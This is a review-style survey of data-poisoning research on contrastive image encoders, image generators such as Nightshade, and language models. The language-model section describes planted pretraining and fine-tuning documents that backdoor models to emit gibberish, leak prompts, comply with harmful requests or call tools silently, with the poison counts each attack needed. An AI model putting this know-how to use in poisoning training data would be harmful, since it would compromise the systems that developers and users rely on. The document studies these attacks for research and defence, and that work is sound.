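A backdoor trigger that survives one set of augmentations may not survive another. On CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues measured a success rate of 98% for CTRL against SimCLR and about 10% against MoCo v2. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, got only 11% to 22% across the same four encoders. When they removed Gaussian blur from the training augmentations, the rates rose to between 40% and 81%. So a developer's routine choice of augmentations, made for reasons unrelated to security, can decide whether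 this attack works.

BLTO designs its trigger by simulating the victim's training. It trains a stand-in encoder on poisoned data, adjusts the trigger so that the encoder places triggered pictures closer to the target class, and repeats both steps. The attacker needs some labeled pictures of that class, and the trigger has to transfer from the stand-in to the real encoder. The trigger seemed to transfer very well on CIFAR-10, with success rates of 91% to 93% in tests by Dai and colleagues and about 99% in tests by Chen and colleagues.

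But Chen and colleagues also tested BLTO's triggers on encoders trained without poisoned data, which still put 80% to 90% of the triggered pictures in the target class. The trigger looks so much like the target class to a network that it works largely as an adversarial example, which needs no poisoning. After correcting for this, they attribute only 9 to 18 percentage points of BLTO's success on CIFAR-10 to the poison.

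### Suppressing the rest of the picture

Chen and colleagues object that earlier attacks depended on a fragile, indirect link between trigger and class and did nothing about the rest of the image. If an attacker pastes a trigger onto a picture of a panda, the encoder still represents the panda, and the panda's features can outweigh the trigger.

They make the point with a little geometry. Let u be the direction of the target class, with length 1, and let v be the representation of a triggered panda. Split v into a part of length α along u and a remainder v⊥ perpendicular to u. The cosine similarity between the triggered panda and the class is then

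α / √(α² + |v⊥|²).

If α is 0.6 and the remainder has length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Halving the remainder to 0.4 raises the similarity to 0.83 without changing α. Earlier attacks concentrate on raising α, while the Noisy Alignment attack tries to both raise α and shrink the remainder.

In this attack, each poisoned picture contains two photographs side by side, one of the target class, such as a badger, and one of anything at all with the trigger on it. When training takes one crop from each photograph, it matches a triggered panda with a badger, then a triggered gate with a badger, and so on. The pandas and gates share only the trigger, so the encoder learns to ignore everything else in a picture that contains it. Chen and colleagues derive the layout that makes such crops most likely.

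On ImageNet-100, with about 650 poisoned images (0.5% of the training set), Noisy Alignment's success rate was between 65% and 97%, depending on the encoder, and accuracy on ordinary images was comparable to that of clean encoders. The success rate still exceeded 50% when 0.2% of the images were poisoned. When Chen and colleagues targeted four classes at once, each with its own trigger, the success rate stayed above 92%.

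An experiment on the training recipe supports the explanation. When the researchers required every crop to cover at least 80% of the picture, so that no crop could contain only one of the two photographs, the attack's success rate dropped from 82% to 0.5%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures also fell, from 66% to 43%, because contrastive learning depends heavily on small crops. Developers therefore can't easily give up the small crops that the attack uses.

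### How well the results reproduce

The table compares the two studies that tested most of these attacks. Each range runs from the least to the most vulnerable of four encoders (SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam). Chen and colleagues used a poison rate of 0.5%, and Dai and colleagues used 1% on CIFAR-10. Chance is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet-100.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues | ImageNet-100, Chen and colleagues | ImageNet-100, Dai and colleagues |
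|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 40–69% | 13–39% | 34–70% | near chance |
| CTRL | 11–22% | 10–98% | 0–5% | near chance |
| CorruptEncoder | not reported | about 10% | 20–55% (improved version) | not tested |
| BLTO | about 99% | 91–93% | 32–78% | about 80% |
| BLTO, corrected for clean encoders | 9–18% | not reported | 23–47% | not reported |
| Noisy Alignment | 73–86% | 88–100% | 65–97% | 85–100% |

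Noisy Alignment worked against every encoder tested in both studies, and Dai and colleagues' results are useful confirmation because they had no part in designing it. Results for the visible patch differ widely. The same attack on ImageNet-100 succeeded in a third to two-thirds of cases in one study and almost never in the other. Differences in patch size, augmentation or training length could each explain the gap, but neither study isolates the cause. Chen and colleagues took their figures at the end of training rather than at the best point during it, which matters because Dai and colleagues saw success rates swing considerably during training on ImageNet-100.

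Later work has answered much of the objection about weak triggers. An attacker can plan the co-occurrence instead of leaving it to chance, and the result no longer depends on one encoder or one dataset. But the older figures depend so much on the training recipe that neither a high nor a low one is a reliable prediction for a developer's own model.

### Clustering without a classifier

*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* shows that co-occurrence can also distort networks that cluster pictures as they train, with no labeled classifier involved. The attack gives each class its own trigger during training, then puts the wrong class's trigger on each picture at test time. On STL-10, with 5% of the pictures poisoned, the clusters matched the true classes for 79% of ordinary pictures but only 9% of triggered ones, which is about chance. The triggers lowered the accuracy of a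 network trained on clean data by only 0.3 points.

The effect was much smaller where the classes were easy to separate. On ImageNet-10, a 5% poisoning rate reduced accuracy on triggered pictures only from 89% to 87%, and even a 20% rate left it at 58%. On the same dataset, at a 10% rate, the accuracy of four clustering methods on triggered pictures ranged from 29% to 73%.

These poison rates are 10 to 40 times those in the ImageNet-100 studies, but the datasets are so small that the number of poisoned pictures is similar; for example, 5 per cent of 13,000 pictures is 650. A more serious limitation is that the main experiments assign triggers by class, which requires knowing each picture's class, although the threat model assumes the attacker has no labels. When the researchers poisoned only one class of ImageNet-10, the attack still worked but did less damage.

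### Attackers who control training

The attacks described so far work only through training data. In BadEncoder, the attacker instead takes a finished encoder and trains it further, so that the representations of triggered pictures move towards the target class and those of ordinary pictures stay where they were. The attacker then has to get someone to use the altered encoder. NIST's taxonomy and *DEFUSE* (2026), a proposed defence, both treat this as a separate scenario from data poisoning.

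Chen and colleagues use BadEncoder as an upper limit for what poisoning could achieve, and in their tests it succeeded about 94% to 98% of the time on ImageNet-100. The limit isn't strict, because on CIFAR-10 Noisy Alignment had a higher success rate than BadEncoder against three of the four encoders.

The most recent attacks in this category target specialised encoders. In *FIDA*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered facial encoders so that a change such as thicker eyebrows triggered the backdoor, and they report success rates of 97% to nearly 100% in classifying race, emotion and age. Accuracy on ordinary faces fell by up to six percentage points, and the faces were only 64 pixels wide. These results don't show what an outsider who can only post pictures online could achieve.

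### Other kinds of self-supervised training

The co-occurrence mechanism relies on matching two views, so it should affect some kinds of training more than others. In self-distillation, a network learns to match the output that a copy of itself gives for another view, but unlike in contrastive learning, nothing pushes unmatched views apart. BYOL and SimSiam work this way, as does DINOv2, a much larger image encoder. Self-distillation does not appear to protect encoders from poisoning, and the order of vulnerability among methods varies between experiments. BYOL was about twice as vulnerable as MoCo v2 in the experiments by Saha and colleagues, but it was the least vulnerable to visible patches in the Noisy Alignment study's tests on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100, that study's own attack worked best against SimSiam and worst against SimCLR.

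Older methods train encoders on tasks other than matching views. RotNet trains a network to predict how far a picture has been rotated, and Jigsaw trains it to put shuffled pieces back in order. Saha and colleagues correctly predicted that both would resist their attack. With RotNet, poisoning raised the number of patched pictures misclassified as Rottweilers only from 51 to 84. But classifiers built on these encoders got only about 20% of ordinary pictures right, which few developers would accept. The low accuracy may explain part of the resistance, since Carlini found that inaccurate semi-supervised models also resisted poisoning.

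Reconstruction is the more serious alternative. A masked autoencoder hides most of a picture and trains the network to fill in the missing parts. It doesn't pull matched views together, so attacks that depend on separate crops would lose their main mechanism. By the reasoning of Saha and colleagues, visible patches should also work less well, but their argument doesn't rule out a backdoor. If a patch appears only on badgers, it helps the network predict fur and stripes in the hidden parts, so training encourages the network to represent the patch and the badger together.

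### From small image sets to large encoders

Poisoning results for image-text encoders seem to carry over to larger datasets fairly well, because the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. When Carlini and Terzis kept the number of patched images at 300 and varied the training set from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, the strength of the backdoor barely changed. With 75 patched images, the backdoor began to weaken once the set was larger than a million pairs. Bigger models were also easier to backdoor. A network with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time.

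Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues ran the largest direct test, on LAION-400M, where replacing 1,000 pictures per target was enough for the attack to succeed in 60% of cases. Most other studies are far smaller because training takes so much compute. Training one model on 3 million pairs took Carlini and Terzis about 100 GPU-hours, and 15 million pairs took about 600. *CleanCLIP* (2023) also uses 3 million pairs, because its authors lacked the compute to train on the 400 million used for the original CLIP.

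An attacker may not need to reach the original training set. In the Noisy Alignment study, the researchers fine-tuned two existing image-text encoders, CLIP and SigLIP, on poisoned pairs, and the backdoor then worked in 99% to 100% of attempts. It also worked every time in a CLIP model they trained from scratch on 50,000 pairs with 250 poisoned ones, which is 0.5% of the data, not 0.05% as they report. A larger network trained from scratch had a 93% backdoor success rate but classified only 16% of ordinary pictures correctly, so it is a poor guide to encoders that people would use.

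There is much less evidence for large image-only encoders. The experiments in the table used images from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-100, usually with a small network, ResNet-18. Results often don't carry over even between those two datasets. For example, CTRL can work on CIFAR-10 but fails on ImageNet-100. When Chen and colleagues trained ordinary supervised classifiers on the visible-patch poison, the attack succeeded 81% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 25% of the time on ImageNet-100. On ImageNet-100, it succeeded at least twice as often against three of the four self-supervised encoders as against the supervised classifier.

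A poison rate of 0.5% on ImageNet-100 is more demanding than it sounds, because it means altering half the pictures of the target class. A billion web photographs might include hundreds of thousands of badgers, and if the attacker has to alter a similar share of them, the attack is out of reach for most outsiders. If several hundred pictures are enough whatever the size of the collection, the attack takes little effort. The CLIP results point towards the second possibility, but every poisoned picture in those experiments came with a caption naming the class.

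## Data meant to make the whole model worse

Most of the attacks on encoders described so far leave accuracy on ordinary pictures almost unchanged, but indiscriminate poisoning is meant to lower it.

Making the whole model worse usually takes far more poison than planting a backdoor. No clean picture contains a backdoor's trigger, so clean data does little to weaken what the model learns about the trigger from the poison, and a fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough in a training set of almost any size. But an attacker who wants a model to be bad at recognising foxes has to outweigh the clean fox pictures, so the damage depends mainly on the poisoned share of the data.

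Few outsiders could poison a large share of a web-scale dataset, but the owner of a collection can poison every item in it. Much of the research on images therefore treats the owner as the attacker. A photographer or a hospital might alter pictures imperceptibly before publishing them, so that anyone who trains on them without permission gets a poor model. Researchers call such pictures unlearnable examples.

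### Pictures that are too easy to match

The first unlearnable examples were designed to defeat supervised training. Their noise is similar in all pictures with the same label, so a classifier learns to recognise the noise and ignores what the pictures show. Contrastive training doesn't use labels, so it gains nothing from this link. On CIFAR-10, one such method reduced a supervised classifier's accuracy to 19.9%, but the contrastive method SimCLR still reached 91.3% on the same pictures, against 91.8% on clean ones. *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) reports these figures and then presents noise designed against contrastive training itself.

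Their method, Contrastive Poisoning, alternates between briefly training an encoder on the noisy pictures and adjusting the noise to lower the encoder's contrastive loss further. The noise may change each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels. It lets an encoder match two views of a picture without using anything the picture shows. After training, two views of a poisoned picture had almost identical representations, while two views of a clean picture could be nearly perpendicular. This noise works on ResNet-18, unlike the random-looking pixels that Saunshi and colleagues added to photographs.

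When every training picture was poisoned, a linear probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.8% to 44.9% for SimCLR, and to between 55% and 57% for MoCo v2 and BYOL. Random noise of the same strength lowered accuracy by less than two points. The damage also carried over to other tasks. When He and colleagues fitted a probe to clean CIFAR-100 pictures using the encoder poisoned on CIFAR-10, the probe was 16.7% accurate, compared with 47.2% with a clean encoder.

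The next table shows SimCLR's accuracy when only part of the data is poisoned. The second column gives the accuracy after the developer throws the poisoned pictures away and trains on the rest.

| Poisoned share | Clean pictures only | With noise made for each picture | With noise shared by a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 44.9% | 68.0% |
| 90% | 70.6% | 59.1% | 76.5% |
| 80% | 78.6% | 72.2% | 80.7% |
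| 50% | 85.2% | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 20% | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| 5% | 89.5% | 89.6% | 89.8% |

At a poison rate of 90%, noise made for each picture left the encoder 11.5 points worse than deleting the poisoned pictures would have. The difference was 1.5 points at 50% and had disappeared at 20%. Differences of a point or two mean little here, since the same method reached 91.8% on fully clean data elsewhere in the study. An outsider limited to 1% of the data would achieve nothing measurable with this noise.

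Adding the same noise to every picture in a class never did as much harm as deleting the pictures. When 90% of the pictures were poisoned, the encoder was about six points more accurate when trained with them than without them, so an unauthorised user would still benefit from taking them.

The owner also has to guess which training method a stranger will use. Noise made for each picture against SimCLR left MoCo v2 at 82% accuracy and BYOL at 85%. Noise shared by a class and made with BYOL transferred better, reducing all three methods to between 57% and 62% and supervised training to 10%, which is chance, but the owner needs labels to make it. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) reports that unlearnable examples made for supervised training fail against unsupervised training, and vice versa. This presumably applies mostly to noise made for each picture.

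*Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) proposes a simpler way to attack both kinds of training. It makes supervised noise as before but applies much stronger augmentations, like those in contrastive training. A model that gives the same label to every augmented version of a picture tends to give those versions similar representations, so noise that makes the labels easy to predict also makes the representations easier to match.

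### Corrupting one concept in an image generator

An attacker who can't outweigh all the clean data can try to outweigh the clean data about one subject. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) applied this idea in *Nightshade* to text-to-image generators, which learn from captioned pictures. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of the nouns they examined each appear with less than 0.04% of the pictures. Even "dog" appears with only about 0.1%.

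The simplest attack posts cat pictures with captions about dogs. It needs 500 to 1,000 pairs, and a filter that checks whether captions match pictures catches most of them. Nightshade hides the mismatch:

1. It selects captions that an existing model's text encoder places close to "dog".
2. It asks an existing generator for typical pictures of a cat.
3. It takes the real dog photograph that belongs to each caption and alters it slightly, until the generator's image encoder gives it nearly the same representation as a cat picture.

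A person sees a dog with a correct caption, but the model trains on the word "dog" together with the features of a cat. With 100 such pictures in its training data, Stable Diffusion XL failed to produce the requested subject about 85% of the time, according to an automatic classifier, compared with below 8% for clean models.

Unlike the constant poison counts reported for backdoors, the figure of 100 depends on how many clean pictures are related to the target. When Shan and colleagues trained a generator from scratch and added more related clean pictures, the poison needed grew in proportion, staying at about 2% of their number. That generator was trained on about 2,260 related pictures per subject, so 2% was about 45. If the same ratio held for a model trained from scratch on LAION-Aesthetic, attacking "dog" would take about 12,000 poisoned pictures.

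Stable Diffusion XL needed so few poisoned pictures because the researchers updated an already trained model instead of training one from scratch. The update used 100,000 new pairs plus the poison, so the poison competed mainly with the few new pictures of dogs. This suggests that regular updates on new web data are a weak point. An older Stable Diffusion model poisoned with 500 pictures still failed 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean pairs.

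The damage spreads to related words. With 100 poisoned pictures for one subject, the failure rate was 76% for the most closely related words (such as "puppy" and "husky" for "dog") and 5% for unrelated subjects, which is no higher than normal. Rewording the prompt therefore doesn't help much.

Shan and colleagues used Nightshade to damage the whole model by poisoning many subjects at once, with 100 pictures each. At 250 subjects, the score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24, where random noise scores 0.20. They call this a moderate number of attacks, but it took 25,000 poisoned pictures alongside 100,000 clean ones, a poison rate of 20%. Nightshade needs few poisoned pictures to ruin one subject, but damaging the whole model still took a large share of the training data.

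### Whether the protection lasts

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade against several filters. A filter that checks whether captions match their images, set to wrongly reject 10% of clean pairs, caught 89% of simple mismatched pairs but only 47% of Nightshade's. Replacing every caption with a machine-written one lowered the attack's success by less than six percentage points, because the captioning model still described a poisoned picture of a dog as a dog. The researchers argue that even a filter that worked would serve the artists, since a developer who discards their pictures is doing what the artists asked.

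Purification strips out the noise and keeps the picture, so the picture can still be used for training. Most published tests of purification concern Glaze, an earlier tool from the team that made Nightshade. Glaze protects an artist's style from someone who fine-tunes a finished image generator on 10 or 20 of the artist's pictures, and it is designed for cases where most of those pictures are protected.

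IMPRESS, an early purifier, alters a protected picture until Stable Diffusion's image compressor encodes and reconstructs it as it would a clean picture. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023) argues that IMPRESS works less well for artists who aren't prominent in the model's original training data, and that it degrades even clean pictures. A later purifier, GrIDPure, did better in *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?* (2023). Stable Diffusion trained on the purified pictures produced high-quality images, including when the pictures had been protected by Glaze, although GrIDPure sometimes removed the texture of oil paint along with the protective noise.

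The Glaze team then released a new version, and *GLEAN* (2024) reports promising results from a purifier trained on it. LightShed goes further by training a network to detect and subtract the noise. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) applies LightShed, without adjustment, to pictures treated with Glaze, Nightshade or both.

Developers who purify pictures have an advantage because they act after the artist. An artist can't strengthen the protection on copies that others have already downloaded, but a developer can keep those copies until a better purifier appears. Still, tests on Glaze don't show how much of Nightshade's effect on pretraining would survive purification, and purifying hundreds of millions of pictures would be expensive.

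Simple image processing can recover most of the accuracy lost to unlearnable examples. When He and colleagues deleted a random quarter of each picture's pixels and filled them in with a standard reconstruction algorithm, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 44.9% to 85.6%, compared with 91.8% on clean data. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to ignore small changes and was the best defence in supervised training, reached 79.3%. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) changes only the training schedule, gradually slowing learning from the network's early layers to its later ones, and claims to defeat all the leading methods of the time.

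### Measuring the damage in a language model

For language models, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how general quality falls as the poison rate rises. Their measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average next-word penalty. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. For each poisoned model they trained a clean twin with the same design, amount of text and training schedule. They then tested both on clean text and calculated

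Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of its clean twin) − 1.

If the clean twin scores 20 and the poisoned model 21, Δ is 5%.

The models had between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained on ordinary web text. The poison consisted of invented chat exchanges whose answers were gibberish or switched into French. The exchanges also contained a trigger, as in a backdoor attack, but Δ measures only the damage to performance on ordinary text. The poison rates, counted in tokens, were higher than in backdoor studies.

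The results fitted a power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the poison rate and C and a are fitted constants. The exponent a describes how quickly the damage shrinks as a developer removes poison. It was usually not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training.

### Why a smooth loss gives an exponent of two

Halder and colleagues prove that a fractional exponent is surprising. Take a model with one parameter θ, a clean loss of θ² and a poison loss of (θ − 1)². Training on the mixture minimises

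(1 − ε) × θ² + ε × (θ − 1)²,

and the minimum is at θ = ε. The clean loss there is ε², so a poison rate of 1% costs 0.0001 and a rate of 0.1% costs 0.000001.

The same thing happens near the clean optimum of any sufficiently smooth loss. Let h be the curvature of the clean loss at its lowest point, and g the slope of the poison loss there. The poison pushes the parameter with a force of about εg and the clean data pulls it back with a force of h per unit of distance, so the parameter moves by about εg/h. At the bottom of a valley the ground is level, so a small step raises the clean loss only by the square of the step:

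½ × h × (εg/h)² = ε²g²/(2h).

The general proof replaces g with a vector and h with a matrix. It assumes that the training loss and the clean test loss can both be written as power series and have their lowest points in the same place. Such series contain only whole powers, and the level ground removes the first power, which leaves a = 2. If training stops before the valley floor, the ground still slopes and a term proportional to ε appears, but that is a whole power too. (For small changes, Δ is nearly the same as the rise in loss.)

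### How rare examples change the exponent

A fractional exponent therefore needs something that isn't smooth. Halder and colleagues get it from heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples with very large values carry much of the information. In their model, the chance that a value exceeds t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means a heavier tail. Training clips every value at a cutoff τ, which limits the effect of any one poisoned example but also discards information from the rare clean examples with large values. The best cutoff depends on the poison rate, which breaks the smoothness.

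When there are many examples for each parameter, clipping at a cutoff τ shifts a parameter's estimate by about τ^(−(q−1)), because it removes the part of the average that lies beyond the cutoff. Each poisoned example can contribute up to about τ to the average, so if a share ε of the examples is poisoned, together they can shift the estimate by about ετ. The damage is the square of the total shift. Leaving out constants, the best cutoff makes the two shifts equal, at τ = ε^(−1/q), and the damage is proportional to ε^(2 − 2/q).

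With q = 4, the exponent is 1.5. At a poison rate of 1%, the best cutoff is 3.2 and each shift is about 0.032, so the damage is about 0.001. At 0.1%, the cutoff rises to 5.6, each shift falls to 0.0056, and the damage falls by a factor of 32, to about 0.00003.

With only a few examples for each parameter, most parameters receive no poison. A share proportional to ε receives a poisoned example, and there is too little clean data to dilute it. The estimates for these parameters move by about τ, so their squared error is about τ². The damage is now about τ^(−q) + ετ². The best cutoff τ is ε^(−1/(q+2)), and the damage is proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)). With q = 4 the exponent is 0.67. At a poison rate of 1% the cutoff is 2.2 and each term is 0.046, while at 0.1% the cutoff is 3.2 and each term is 0.01.

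| Situation (q = 4) | Exponent a | Damage falls by, if the poison rate is cut tenfold | Damage falls by, if it is cut a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples per parameter | 0.67 | 4.6 times | 22 times |
| Many examples per parameter | 1.5 | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| Smooth loss at a clean optimum | 2 | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Filtering out 90% of the poison therefore helps much less when data is scarce relative to the number of parameters. Simulations of this simplified model matched both formulas for q between 1.5 and 4. Which formula applies depends on whether the poison rate or the number of parameters per example approaches zero first. If the number of parameters per example stays fixed while the poison rate shrinks, the damage eventually follows the formula with the smaller exponent.

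### From the simplified model to real training

Language model training has no explicit cutoff, but Halder and colleagues argue that stopping it after a limited time works like one. Training quickly fits the parameters along directions where the loss curves steeply and barely moves them where it is nearly flat. Longer training reaches more of the flat directions, where the model still has clean patterns to learn and where a little poison can move the parameters a long way. The researchers measured the curvature of the loss for a model with 168 million parameters and found signs of the heavy tail their argument depends on. They describe the link to language models as a modelling hypothesis that future work has to establish.

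The weakest part of the link is training time. In their formula for language models, the damage after a fixed amount of training is a term proportional to ε plus a term proportional to ε². The fractional exponent appears only if training lasts longer at lower poison rates, but the experiments compare models trained for the same time. To reconcile the two, the researchers assume that their training runs happened to be about as long as the theory requires.

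The sum of the linear and quadratic terms could also look like a power law. On a logarithmic plot, its slope is exactly 1.5 where the terms are equal, and the curve looks nearly straight over a modest range of poison rates. This could explain exponents between 1 and 2, though the researchers argue that a linear term alone doesn't explain the results for their larger models. If both terms are positive, the sum can't explain the exponents below 1 that they report for smaller models late in training.

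Halder and colleagues also warn that the fitted law may not hold at very low poison rates, where the smaller exponent could apply. Even then, the general damage would be small. Suppose a poison rate of 1% raised perplexity by 1%. At a rate of 0.01%, the rise would be 0.001% with an exponent of 1.5 and 0.05% with an exponent of 0.67. Few people could post enough junk text to make a large language model noticeably worse overall.

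## Planted documents in language model pretraining

If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training corpus to plant a backdoor in a language model, a corpus 100 times as large requires 100 times as much poisoned text, but if a fixed number of documents is enough, the attacker needs the same number however large the corpus is. Either way, the backdoor also has to survive post-training, for which developers choose data more carefully.

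### Poisoning a fixed share

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained language models from scratch in five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from poisoned documents inserted at random positions. These documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant. An outsider would not know the developer's chat layout, so the researchers copied the layouts of five other models, all different from their own. They then post-trained every model with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to reproduce good answers, and direct preference optimisation, which trains it to favour the better of two answers.

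Three of the four attacks tested in "Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs" still had measurable effects after post-training. The first is a denial-of-service backdoor, which makes the model produce gibberish when a trigger appears in the prompt. The poisoned models did this for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, and their output without it looked like a clean model's. The second backdoor makes the model repeat its own prompt, which can contain a company's private instructions. Poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more of their prompts this way than clean models did in response to a carefully written request. The third attack has no trigger, and it biased the models towards one product over another or a false claim over a true one.

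The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, failed. After post-training, the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones. The trigger still changed their answers, which often became incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn the intended behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues had found earlier in 2024 that safety training didn't remove backdoors, but they had inserted theirs by fine-tuning a finished model on a large amount of malicious data.

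The researchers also tested the denial-of-service attack at lower poison rates. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and at 0.001%, or a million tokens, it still clearly survived post-training. They did not test lower rates for the other attacks.

They argue that an outsider could reach 0.1% through Wikipedia alone, which made up 4.3% of their source corpus. An attacker with edits in 6.5% of Wikipedia would control about 0.27% of the corpus. The argument is weaker for the newer corpus that Graf and colleagues examined, where the same edits would reach only about 0.004% of the documents.

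The experiment couldn't show whether the share or the number of poisoned tokens mattered, because every model trained on the same amount of text. A poison rate of 0.001% was always a million tokens.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the number of poisoned documents from their share of the training data by giving larger models more data, as developers do. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute among others, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for balancing model size against data. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained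 each combination with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

The backdoor was again denial of service. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned into gibberish after the trigger. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of what it wrote. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because at that point the text is visibly damaged.

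With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at the end of training for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with what a fixed poisoning rate of 0.1% would have required.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
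| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 poisoned documents had about the same effect on both. The backdoors also appeared at similar stages of training. Each model had seen about half of its poisoned documents by the halfway point, regardless of the amount of clean text, so the timing also suggests that the number of poisoned documents was what mattered. The results were most similar across models with 500 poisoned documents.

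Souly and colleagues tried only three counts, so the minimum number of planted documents needed to produce this behaviour could be anywhere between 100 and 250. It could also differ for other behaviours.

### Changing the ratio, density and order

Training dozens more models from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers ran their other pretraining tests on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. They resumed training from a checkpoint and added poisoned documents that taught the model to switch from English to German after the trigger. Switching languages is a more specific behaviour than producing gibberish, and it is just as easy to measure before post-training.

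In one test, the poison rate ranged from 0.1% to 5% over 300 training steps. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, even when some had seen far more clean text.

The density of poisoned examples within batches did have some effect. Language models update their parameters once per batch of training data. When half of a batch was poisoned, the model needed more poisoned examples in total than when a tenth was. The researchers hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison, and that packing more poisoned examples into each batch spreads them over fewer updates. This would matter little to an outside attacker, whose documents would be scattered. If 250 documents landed at random among Pythia's 143,000 batches, at least two would share a batch in only about one run in five.

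To test whether earlier clean training protects a model, Souly and colleagues inserted fully poisoned batches after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, with the learning rate (the size of each update) held constant. The attack reached a high success rate after four poisoned batches in all three cases, although the last model had trained on four times as much clean text as the first. Four batches hold about 4,100 examples, 16 times the 250 in the paper's main result. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because fully poisoned batches deliver poison inefficiently, but they show that the number of examples needed can vary widely with the circumstances.

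Later training on clean text weakens a backdoor. When the researchers put five poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's training and then continued with clean text, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of further steps. In three other runs, backdoors that all started near 100% success faded at different speeds. One dropped faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The researchers say they can't explain the differences from three runs.

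Poisoning left Pythia's general ability intact, with a backdoored model scoring within one percentage point of the original on seven standard tests. At first, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor too, but a little more training on clean data nearly eliminated these activations. A backdoor planted early in training would therefore be harder to notice.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data

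Souly and colleagues repeated the comparison for fine-tuning, where an attacker would need access to data that developers usually control, for instance by working for a contractor. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For a backdoor that switched its answers to German, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

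The researchers searched for a formula that fitted these results and got

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, raising n a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000, raises the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate by only about 17%. This is why they call the number nearly constant and not constant. They warn that many other formulas would fit the same results, so this one is a poor basis for predictions about much larger datasets.

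Other details of the training mattered more than the amount of clean data. Reducing the learning rate sixteenfold raised the number of poisoned examples needed to attack GPT-3.5 Turbo from 20 to 90. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. When they came at the end, 100 were enough for the attack to succeed at a constant learning rate, but it failed if the learning rate had fallen by then, as it does in many training recipes.

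*SilentCall* (2026), a later study, gives further evidence that a backdoor's success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. It describes 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that makes an agent call a tool without the user noticing. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples, but showed no steady trend as the share of poisoned data increased.

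The count in *SilentCall* was more than ten times higher than the one for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so an attacker couldn't rely on a number from one experiment in another. The clean data in those runs also varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, which is a much narrower test than a hundredfold range. The clean examples had a different role too, because they taught the model not to call the tool without the trigger. An attacker who adds more poison than there is clean data therefore risks a backdoor that activates even when the trigger is absent.

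### Why a count could matter more than a share

Nobody has established why the count matters more, and the proposed explanations have varying support. The simplest, which also applies to images, is that clean data almost never contains the trigger and so does little to weaken the backdoor.

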